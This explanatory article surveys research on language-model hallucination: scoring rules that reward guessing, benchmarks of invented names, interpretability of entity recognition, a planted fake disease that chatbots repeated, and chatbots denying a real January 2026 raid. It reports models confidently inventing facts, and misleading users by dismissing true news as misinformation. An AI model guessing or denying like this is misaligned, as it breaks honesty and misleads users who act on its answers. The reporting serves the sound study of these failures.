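The later work also derives these errors from a more general result. Imagine a judge who reads statements and has to label each one valid or false. Any language model can serve as such a judge if we choose a cut-off and call a statement valid when its string probability is higher. Kalai and colleagues set the cut-off at one divided by the number of false candidates. They test the judge on a mixture in which half the statements come from real text and half are random falsehoods. Their theorem links the judge's mistakes to the model's own:

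error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − (valid candidates / false candidates) − δ

As a small example, take 100 people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. There are 100 true statements about their birthdays and 36,400 false ones. A model with nothing to go on gives each statement a probability of 1/36,500, which is just below the cut-off of 1/36,400. The judge therefore rejects everything. It is right about all the false statements and wrong about all the true ones, so its error rate is one half. In this case δ is zero, and the formula gives

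2 × ½ − 100/36,400 ≈ 0.997

When the model writes, 36,400 of its 36,500 equally likely statements are false, which is also a rate of about 0.997.

The judge in the proof can make two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting a false statement, which happens only when the statement's probability is above the cut-off, so the model writes it fairly often. The second is rejecting true statements, which means the model has given them too little probability. Because a calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about the right total probability, the missing probability must have gone to other statements in that group, nearly all of which are false.

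Anything that makes statements hard to judge therefore also makes them hard to write correctly. One cause is the absence of a pattern, as with birthdays. Another is a model poorly suited to the task. Language models from the 1980s often chose each word based only on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the word is too far back. If sentences with "She" and "He" are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

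A better model can remove this second kind of error. When asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that isn't in the training text.

### When a guess costs nothing

The theorems so far concern base models. Developers then train these models further, partly to stop them from inventing facts. This often helps, but it can also make the models less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched its success rate before this training, but less closely afterwards. Since finished assistants may not be calibrated, their remaining hallucinations require another explanation.

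Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, however small the chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten well-known tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, may give it some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

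Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. O4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold, t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

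p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. "I don't know" scores zero, so the model should answer only when it is more confident than the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 80% sure | Expected score for a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0.60 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | 0.20 | −2.99 |
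| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | −1.00 | −8.97 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2.) A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first three thresholds and abstain at the last. Guessing a birthday raises the expected score only when wrong answers carry no penalty.

If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −56.2. This reverses their ranking, though both models would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time. Neither model had been told of a penalty for wrong answers.

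Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule changes which methods look worth using. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. In another version, the prompt offered half a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. Scored with that penalty, the method raised GPT-5's result from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved. With penalties of 3 and 9, and the credit for abstaining set to match, all four models scored below zero without the method, even though the prompt stated the credit.

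These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing and that a different scoring rule can favour a more careful method. They don't show how much of an assistant's everyday guessing comes from such scores, because the researchers did not train a model under either rule. Users also rarely state a threshold, so a model has to infer from the question that an error about a lift's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym.

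### Measuring how often models guess

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) does this in the main score of AA-Omniscience, its set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that were public or had become too easy, and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Accuracy on the test now counts for 10% of the firm's overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%.

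Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it didn't answer correctly. The firm reports accuracy separately. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer, rather than refusing, when it lacks the right one. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of all its answers are false, and a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

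Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, which gives 24 wrong answers. Another gets 40 right and guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest, which gives three.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses often | Score of the model that seldom guesses |
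|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 36 | 37 |
| 3 | −12 | 31 |
| 9 | −156 | 13 |

Someone who will check every answer anyway may prefer the first model, but someone who will act on the answers without checking needs the second.

By the same measure, o4-mini guessed on 97% of the SimpleQA questions it didn't answer correctly, and GPT-5-mini on 25%. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini always to make its best guess, it guessed on 98%. The model had the same training both times, so the theorem about one-off facts can't explain the increase.

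### Errors and coverage

A model that never answers makes no errors but isn't much use. Computer scientists have used a guessing game to study how much a program can say without saying anything false. One player secretly chooses a set of valid statements from a known collection of possible sets, then reveals one statement each turn and must eventually reveal them all. After each turn, the program has to produce a valid statement that the player hasn't revealed, and nobody tells it whether it was right.

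Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that the program can succeed whenever the possible sets can be arranged in a numbered list, even an infinite one. It may make mistakes at first, but after some finite time it produces only valid new statements, even though it may never find out which set the player chose.

The program can succeed without that knowledge by being cautious. Suppose the possible sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 4, of 8 and so on, and the player has revealed 8, 16 and 24. A cautious program continues with multiples of 8, which are valid in every set that fits the examples. If the secret set is the even numbers, this program is never wrong, but it can produce only a quarter of them. A bolder program that names any whole number can produce all the even numbers, but about half of its answers are wrong. In this game, later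 examples will show which set is the secret one. In harder games, the examples never do, and the cautious program may cover a share of the valid statements that shrinks toward zero.

Later researchers asked how much coverage a program has to give up. Kalai and colleagues note in a summary of this work that, for many collections, a program can't avoid errors if it must be able to produce the full range of valid statements. A less demanding measure is the share of the secret set that the program itself ever names. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Fan Wei found a method that, for every numbered list of sets, names at least half of the secret set and makes only a finite number of errors. No method can guarantee more, because the player may reveal the other half first, and the program gets no credit for repeating it.

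Panigrahi and colleagues then allowed the errors to continue forever and limited only how often they occur. One of their constructions is like a journey along a road that forks after every town. The first town has one shop, the second has two, and so on. Each day the traveller reports one shop in the current town, and moves on after reporting them all. The program has a map of every town but doesn't know the route, and each day it must name an unreported shop along it.

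As long as the current town has unreported shops, the program can name one and be right. On the day the traveller reports the last shop, the program has to guess which road comes next, and in the worst case the traveller takes the other one. That makes one error per town. The first m towns take 1 + 2 + … + m days, so the error rate is

m / (m(m + 1)/2) = 2/(m + 1)

This is 18% after ten towns, 2% after a hundred and 0.2% after a thousand. The errors become rarer, but no program can stop making them against such a traveller.

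The result changes if the traveller must follow a rule that someone could write down, such as always turning left or alternating left and right. All such rules can be put in a numbered list, so by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem a program can eventually stop making errors. This matches Kalai and Vempala's distinction between systematic facts, such as a route that follows a rule, and arbitrary ones, such as a birthday or a turn that follows no rule.

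Panigrahi and colleagues show that collections can be ranked by the error rate they require. For any rate above zero, such as 10%, there is a collection for which a program can keep its long-run error rate to 10% but no lower. In the most extreme case, the player may choose any infinite set of whole numbers. The player can then ensure that the program is never right by always revealing a number larger than any that either side has mentioned, so that the numbers the program has named never turn up later.

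Allowing more errors does not always improve coverage. For any coverage up to one half and any error rate above zero, there is a collection that the program can handle at exactly those levels. It can't handle that collection with fewer errors, and allowing any number of additional errors wouldn't increase its coverage. So a developer can't use these results to calculate how much coverage a chatbot would gain by making more errors. The ranking also concerns collections too large for any numbered list, and it assumes an opponent who adapts to the program's answers, which ordinary text doesn't do.

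### What the proofs leave open

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is stronger than its theorem. They write that the result should not lead anyone to think hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that it isn't, because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know." It would predict ordinary text very badly and so would not be calibrated, but people asking it for a fact don't need it to predict text.

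Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search and retrieval reduced hallucination, but their analysis of errors also applies to models with these tools. A search tool can find an obituary that appeared only once in the training text, or one published after the training cutoff. Kalai and Vempala note that looking facts up could help even if the database contained only the training text, because a database stores titles more reliably than a neural network does. If the search finds nothing, the model can report that, but under right-or-wrong grading it would still score better by guessing. The model also has to detect that it lacks the fact. Researchers have measured a similarity between rare and non-existent concepts in models, so this may be difficult with obscure subjects.

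The theorems also don't give the probability that a particular answer is false. They concern the average over a class of facts, and few users could find out how many facts of that class appear once in a model's training text. The average can also mislead users about individual answers. In the birthday example, 20% of the statements are false, including almost all of those about unseen people but almost none about famous people.

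The theorems also don't apply to inventions that a model labels as such. They concern plausible falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues make an exception for fiction that a user requests. The theorems therefore don't cover a sentence that begins "suppose that hail fell on Marrow Wells on 14 August 2019". The consequences of that premise depend largely on systematic facts, such as how hard a walnut-sized hailstone hits a window.

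If the model reports the same storm as news, some details depend on a record more than others. The date and the eleven minutes are arbitrary, so a model that hasn't read about the storm can only make them up. It could use the size of the hailstones and the thickness of the glass to work out that the windows would break. A reader with limited time should therefore check names, dates and figures against a source first, even when the explanation around them is sound.

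## Questions about events and things that do not exist

A guess at someone's birthday has a small chance of being right, even if the date appears in no text. But a train crash that never happened has no date or place, so any answer that supplies one is wrong. This makes invented names useful for testing, because researchers can count false answers without looking up true ones.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 language models with questions about 62,411 invented names. One is "Delta Air train crash". Delta Air Lines is a real company and train crashes happen, but the researchers found no record of an event with that name.

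### Building names that sound real

The collection has 36,901 terms, mostly from medicine and science with some from law, and 25,510 entities, such as events, places and creative works. Jung and Gonen made each term by replacing half of the words in a real one. Some replacements are blends, such as "entermolecule" (from "enteric" and "macromolecule"), which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Others are real words in a new place, such as the drug name "levamisole" in "levamisole dermatitis".

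To invent entity names, the researchers split real names into common patterns and the rarer words that make each name specific, then recombined the parts. For example, they joined "Battle for" and "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner". "Delta Air train crash" seems to have been made the same way.

Some of these combinations are real, so the researchers searched for 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, books and academic papers. They tried four styles of capitalisation and rejected the 31,001 names that appeared at least once. They then dropped more names so that no pattern would appear too often.

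Two people rated a small sample of the names without knowing the subjects. They found the invented terms about as well formed and specific as rare real ones, but the invented entities seemed less specific than real ones, averaging 2.64 out of 5 compared with 3.62. "Triathlon at the Shooting Championships", for example, could pass for a loose description of several events.

### Where did the train crash?

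Jung and Gonen asked where the Delta Air train crash took place. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave "North Tarrytown train disaster" as another name for it. Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but added that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. The researchers marked the details in all three replies as hallucinated.

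The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of answers that don't abstain. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, questions the name, asks for context, suggests that the user meant something else, or offers a meaning that it clearly labels as a guess. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the answers. On a sample of 120, it agreed with four human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

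Models differed widely in how often they answered as if an invented accident were real. When asked where 680 such accidents had happened, Gemma 3 12B did this 80% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B less than 5% of the time.

### Asking whether and asking what

Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered four kinds of question about every name. The table shows their average hallucination rates, with each category of name weighted equally. It also shows the rates for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, on smaller sets of about 1,100 terms and 1,200 entities.

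| Kind of question | Example | Six open models | Gemini 3.6 Flash, terms | Gemini 3.6 Flash, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is "Delta Air train crash" a real event? | 16.2% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| Meaning | What do you know about the event "Delta Air train crash"? | 33.4% | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| Date | When did it happen? | 22.0% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| Place | Where did it happen? | 28.7% | 27.1% | 27.7% |

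The models were much more likely to reject a name when the question asked directly whether the thing existed. The names were the same for each kind of question, so they can't explain the difference. Jung and Gonen attribute it to presupposition, meaning that the other questions take the thing's existence for granted, as a question about Freedonia's capital does.

But presupposition doesn't explain all of it. "When did it happen?" assumes the crash happened at least as firmly as "What do you know about it?", yet it led to fewer inventions. Jung and Gonen suggest that asking for a date or place narrows the answer, whereas a question about meaning can have many plausible answers. Questions about a term's origin, uses or relation to other terms also produced more inventions than questions about dates and places.

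The existence question also makes rejection easy, because "no" is an ordinary answer to it. A question about meaning can have a sensible answer even if nobody has used the phrase before. For example, most doctors could work out that "levamisole dermatitis" would be skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. A model that offers this explanation as a guess counts as abstaining, but one that presents it as a definition counts as hallucinating. This may help explain why Gemini 3.6 Flash had its highest hallucination rate on the meanings of terms.

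A user's simplest precaution is to ask the model whether a thing exists before asking anything else about it. A "yes" is still weak evidence, since Gemma 3 12B accepted 46% of the invented names when asked directly.

### Larger, reasoning and specialist models

Larger models did not always do better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of making up locations for invented entities fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 8B made up a location for 4% of them and Llama 3.3 70B for 36%. The larger Llama was slightly better at rejecting terms when asked whether they existed, with an error rate of 11% compared with 14%.

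However, a low rate can come from a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen also asked some of the models about common real things, and found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most often on invented names, also tended to abstain more often on real ones. They didn't report this comparison for the larger Llama and Qwen models, so some of the apparent decline with size may come from a greater willingness to answer questions of any kind, which a user would want for real events.

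Reasoning models rejected most of the invented names when asked whether they existed, but often failed on the other questions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a location for 80% of the invented entities at its low reasoning setting and 68% at its medium setting. More reasoning seems to have helped, but the 68% covers only the answers the model finished before it reached the length limit, which were about half. If the questions that took longest were also the most likely to produce an invention, the improvement could be smaller than it appears. At the high setting, the model finished so few answers that the researchers reported no rate.

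The study also does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. It compares reasoning models with models of different sizes from different developers, and Gemma 3 12B, which isn't in the reasoning group, had some of the highest rates.

Specialist training had mixed effects on hallucination. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated about 47% of the time on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But a medical version of Mistral 7B hallucinated more often than the general model (76% compared with 67%), as did a legal version on invented legal terms (90% compared with 64%). Training on a field's documents may teach a model to write fluently about the field without teaching it which terms are real.

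Even answers that count as abstentions can contain errors, as Qwen's grounded plane shows. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 (17% of the full sample) contained something false or non-existent. Readers may be especially inclined to trust such details when they follow a statement that the model can't find the Delta crash.

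### Invented names and rare real ones

Many people ask about obscure diseases and minor historical events, though few need to ask about invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen therefore tested whether models treat invented names as they treat rare real ones. For the real names, they selected rare ones that appeared at most 15 times in the Dolma corpus and common ones that appeared at least 500 times.

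Across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two groups of names, the abstention rates for invented and rare things had a correlation of 0.777. The correlation between the rates for invented and common things was only 0.306. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 60% of the variation in the first comparison and 9% in the second.

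The models also abstained in similar ways. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty or asking for context, and measured the distance between two sets of them:

distance = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of type k in each set. The result is the share of abstentions that would have to change type for the sets to match. The median was 0.09 between invented and rare things, and 0.43 between invented and common things. Abstentions about common things more often treated the thing as real but the question as inapplicable, for example because a concept has no location. However, the boundaries between types are unclear, and people agreed only moderately on which type an answer belonged to.

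These results support using invented names to estimate how readily a model will answer questions about obscure subjects, but not how often its answers will be wrong. Any location a model gives for the invented Delta crash is false, but it may correctly locate a little-known real crash. A model could therefore answer questions about invented and rare events equally often and still be right about many of the rare ones.

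### Is the thing really missing?

A name's absence from a corpus does not prove that the thing doesn't exist. Dolma's text ends in 2023, and people constantly coin new terms and hold new events. Dolma may also contain the thing under a slightly different name.

Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of their names in two more ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search identified 104 (4.6%) as existing. The model also suggested other wordings for each name, and for 156 names (6.9%) at least one of these appeared in Dolma. Removing either group changed hallucination rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. The benchmark's labels therefore contain mistakes, but too few to affect its main findings. A user would still need to check an individual name further, especially for something like a small exhibition, which could easily leave no trace.

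Many consumer chatbots now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps, probably because a search for an invented name returns nothing and the model abstains. They point out that searches work less well in some languages, and that hospitals and security agencies may not allow them. A rare term may also bring up a few pages that the model misunderstands. Searching also causes problems when somebody has published false pages about the subject.

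### How a model recognises a name

A model needs some way to distinguish names it can recall facts about from names it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of this distinction in two Gemma 2 models and later in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

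They then examined the list of numbers that each layer computes at the end of a name. A tool known as a sparse autoencoder rewrites such a list, x, as a sum of a few patterns chosen from thousands:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern, each a is how active the pattern is, and b is a constant. Most of the a's are zero for any given name. To find patterns that respond to familiarity, the researchers calculated

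separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

In an invented example, a pattern active for 85% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation of 0.80. They chose the patterns whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, to avoid choosing a pattern that worked only for songs.

The best patterns were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one responded to names such as LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to Wilson Brown, a made-up player, and to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The second pattern could therefore detect a small change to a famous name, at least in these examples.

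To test whether the patterns affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's internal state while it answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all 100 questions about unfamiliar names. It could even make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model to stop it producing this pattern. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown when it had previously declined to answer.

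The effects were weaker in the other two models, and the added patterns were about twice as large as the model's whole internal state at that point. Still, the researchers used random patterns of the same strength as a control, and removing the "unknown" pattern also had an effect, so familiarity does seem to influence whether the model refuses. The researchers found the patterns in the base model, so assistant training probably connected refusals to a signal that was already there.

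The patterns also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some of its attention components normally copy information from a name to the place where the answer begins. They copy less from unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "unknown" pattern reduced copying even from familiar ones.

But the model's answer doesn't always reflect this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, it still leaned towards "yes". As with impossible events, the internal state contained better information than the answer.

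### When recognition switches off "I don't know"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They traced how groups of internal features, similar to Ferrando and colleagues' patterns, affected one another and the model's answer.

One language model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although it did not recognise the name. When a user asked it about Batkin as an assistant, it apologised and replied that it could find no definite record of him. In the assistant setting, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. The name Michael Jordan suppresses them enough for the model to reply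 "Basketball".

The researchers could partly reverse these results. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who contributed to the study, Claude replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

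Lindsey and colleagues warn that they have found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far more than the features normally vary, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong effect in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method also relies on a simplified copy of the model, and gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

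If models like Gemma 3 12B work similarly, "Delta Air train crash" might lead them to hallucinate because each part is familiar even though the whole name is not. Neither interpretability study tested names of this kind. In PhantomBench, names closer to a real one tended to produce more hallucinations, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.21. The reaction to "Turquoise Submarine" shows that familiar words don't always make a whole name seem familiar.

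A name can be familiar even if the thing it refers to does not exist. Anyone who has seen *Duck Soup* knows the name of its fictional country, Freedonia, but most real villages are unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues checked 283 real songs released after the models' training cutoff, and the "unknown" patterns were active more often for these as well. Such a signal can help a model abstain when it lacks information, but it does not distinguish an obscure real song from an invented one. This may be why models treat rare and invented names so similarly. Because the signal tracks familiarity, someone could also make an invented thing seem real by writing about it.

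### A disease with published papers

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, did this with an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, her team posted two blog articles and two preprints (research papers that no journal has reviewed). These described the condition as sore eyes and discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recounts that the papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". The authors wrote in the methods section that the whole paper and its 50 patients were made up. They also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed "Lord of the Rings" among their funders.

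In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a disease invented by scientists, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it. The journal *Nature* reported these replies two years later, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises them. Some were replies to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention it.

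Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. These accounts show that chatbots could suggest the invented disease, but they give no hallucination rate because they don't include how many conversations the team tried or how many failed.

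She describes the project as a demonstration of how web material enters training data. The timing suggests that live search also contributed, because the replies appeared within months of the first posts and developers usually take longer than that to train and release a model.

People believed the papers too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, cited the hoax as an emerging condition. The study itself was real and examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The journal retracted the article in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease seem more credible to chatbots.

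A model that invents a location for the Delta crash adds something no source contains, whereas one that described bixonimania was repeating sources that existed but were false. A test that only compared the bixonimania reply with its sources might therefore pass it. Searching was also less likely to help than with the Delta crash, because a search in 2024 could find two papers on bixonimania, and the model would have had to notice what was wrong with them. Models have trouble noticing such problems, as the clinical trials of toasters showed.

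A user can at least check whether the sources are independent. Two preprints by the same lead author, two blog posts, and an article citing these sources all lead back to one team. A real disease that affects people who use screens should also appear in records from hospitals and patients with no connection to that team.

### An exam on an imaginary organ

Researchers can also test models on an invented subject without showing them its textbooks. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) uses the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist. A doctor wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote exam questions based on it. This produced 488 questions in English and the same number in French, each with four possible answers.

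The models then took the exam without seeing the textbooks and averaged 63.8%. Two doctors each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

No model could have learned the facts, so the extra points must have come from clues in the questions and answers or from resemblances to real medicine. Griot and colleagues tested this by removing the questions and showing DeepSeek-V3 only the four answers. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it saw the questions, and it didn't simply choose the longest or shortest answer. Someone who always eliminated two wrong answers and then guessed would score 50%.

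Its written reasoning shows some of the methods it may have used. It preferred one answer because specific options are often correct in exams, and another because it looked most like something an examiner would write. It also assumed that the organ's autoimmune disease would resemble real ones. These are reasonable ways to guess, and some of the reasoning described the subject as fictional.

Elsewhere, the model wrote that "Glianorex Imagery Sonography" was the most specific test for an inflamed Glianorex because it showed the damaged tissue directly. It had no source for this, and the claim led it to a wrong answer. The model hallucinated when it stated an invented medical fact to justify its choice. Choosing an answer was not in itself a hallucination, because the exam offered no option for "this organ does not exist".

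The exam may have favored language models because language models wrote the questions. They may have made correct answers sound different from wrong ones in ways that other models detect more easily than doctors do. Griot and colleagues used two models to write the questions so that the result would not depend on one, but two models can produce similar wording. The comparison group was also small, with only two doctors, though both found they had to guess.

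Even so, the result weakens the claim that a high multiple-choice score proves medical knowledge. Models that did better on real medical exam questions also tended to do better on the English Glianorex questions (R² of about 0.60). Some of their success on real exams may therefore come from test-taking skill, although more capable models could be better at both for other reasons. Training on medical exam questions raised the scores of two small models in English but not in French.

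A model that passes an exam on a rare disease could still invent symptoms of that disease when a patient asks an open-ended question. To separate knowledge from exam technique, Griot and colleagues recommend open-ended questions and simulated consultations in which the model has to decide what to ask next.

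## A real event that chatbots denied

Chatbots that describe invented train crashes can also deny real events. Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked targets in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that there had been explosions in the capital, that President Donald Trump had announced the capture, and that Venezuela's vice president was demanding proof that Maduro was alive.

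Shortly before 9 a.m. in New York, the magazine *WIRED* asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

### Two denials

Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. It suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation had confused the user, or that the user had mistaken sanctions, charges and rhetoric for military action. Perplexity answered that credible reporting did not support the premise, and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

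The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got the news right. One question to each service is too few to show how often any of them would have failed, but it shows that a chatbot could have answered correctly at the time.

ChatGPT's reply would have been fairly good if the user had asked about the Delta Air train crash, because it rejected the presupposition and offered an innocent explanation for the supposed mistake. ChatGPT was wrong to respond this way to a question about a real event without checking the news.

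### Old data and a missing search

The ChatGPT version that *WIRED* used had a training cutoff of September 2024, 16 months before the raid. Its training text therefore contained nothing about the months when Trump assembled forces in the region, authorised attacks on boats and blockaded oil tankers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maduro Captured, Indicted After US Airstrikes on Venezuela*. Without that history, a raid on Caracas looked very improbable. The raid also surprised some well-informed people. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told reporters that the administration had repeatedly assured him it was not pursuing military action, according to MPR News (2026).

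*WIRED* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, disagrees. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that the service had failed to search the first time.

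Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automated system decides from the prompt and its context whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told *WIRED* that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean the system spent less computing power on it and may have relied on old information. If so, the system may have skipped the search because the question seemed improbable. CJR calls the failure a product defect, because the companies advertise search as the way to keep answers current.

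Marcus argues more broadly that language models are stuck in the time of their training and lack stable models of the world that they can revise, so they will keep failing when something new happens. When he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, it no longer made the mistake, and he inferred that OpenAI had patched it. He expects companies to go on fixing such errors one at a time.

CJR explains this case better, since Claude and Gemini also run on language models with training cutoffs. But its second test doesn't show why ChatGPT searched on 5 January. OpenAI may have made the change that Marcus suspected, or the growing coverage may have affected the decision to search. A missing search also explains only why ChatGPT didn't know about the raid, not why it denied the raid instead of replying that its information ended in 2024.

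### The year in a model's grammar

Developers often put today's date in the instructions a chatbot receives. But van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that this has less effect than one might expect. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the current year implied by the model's choice of tense.

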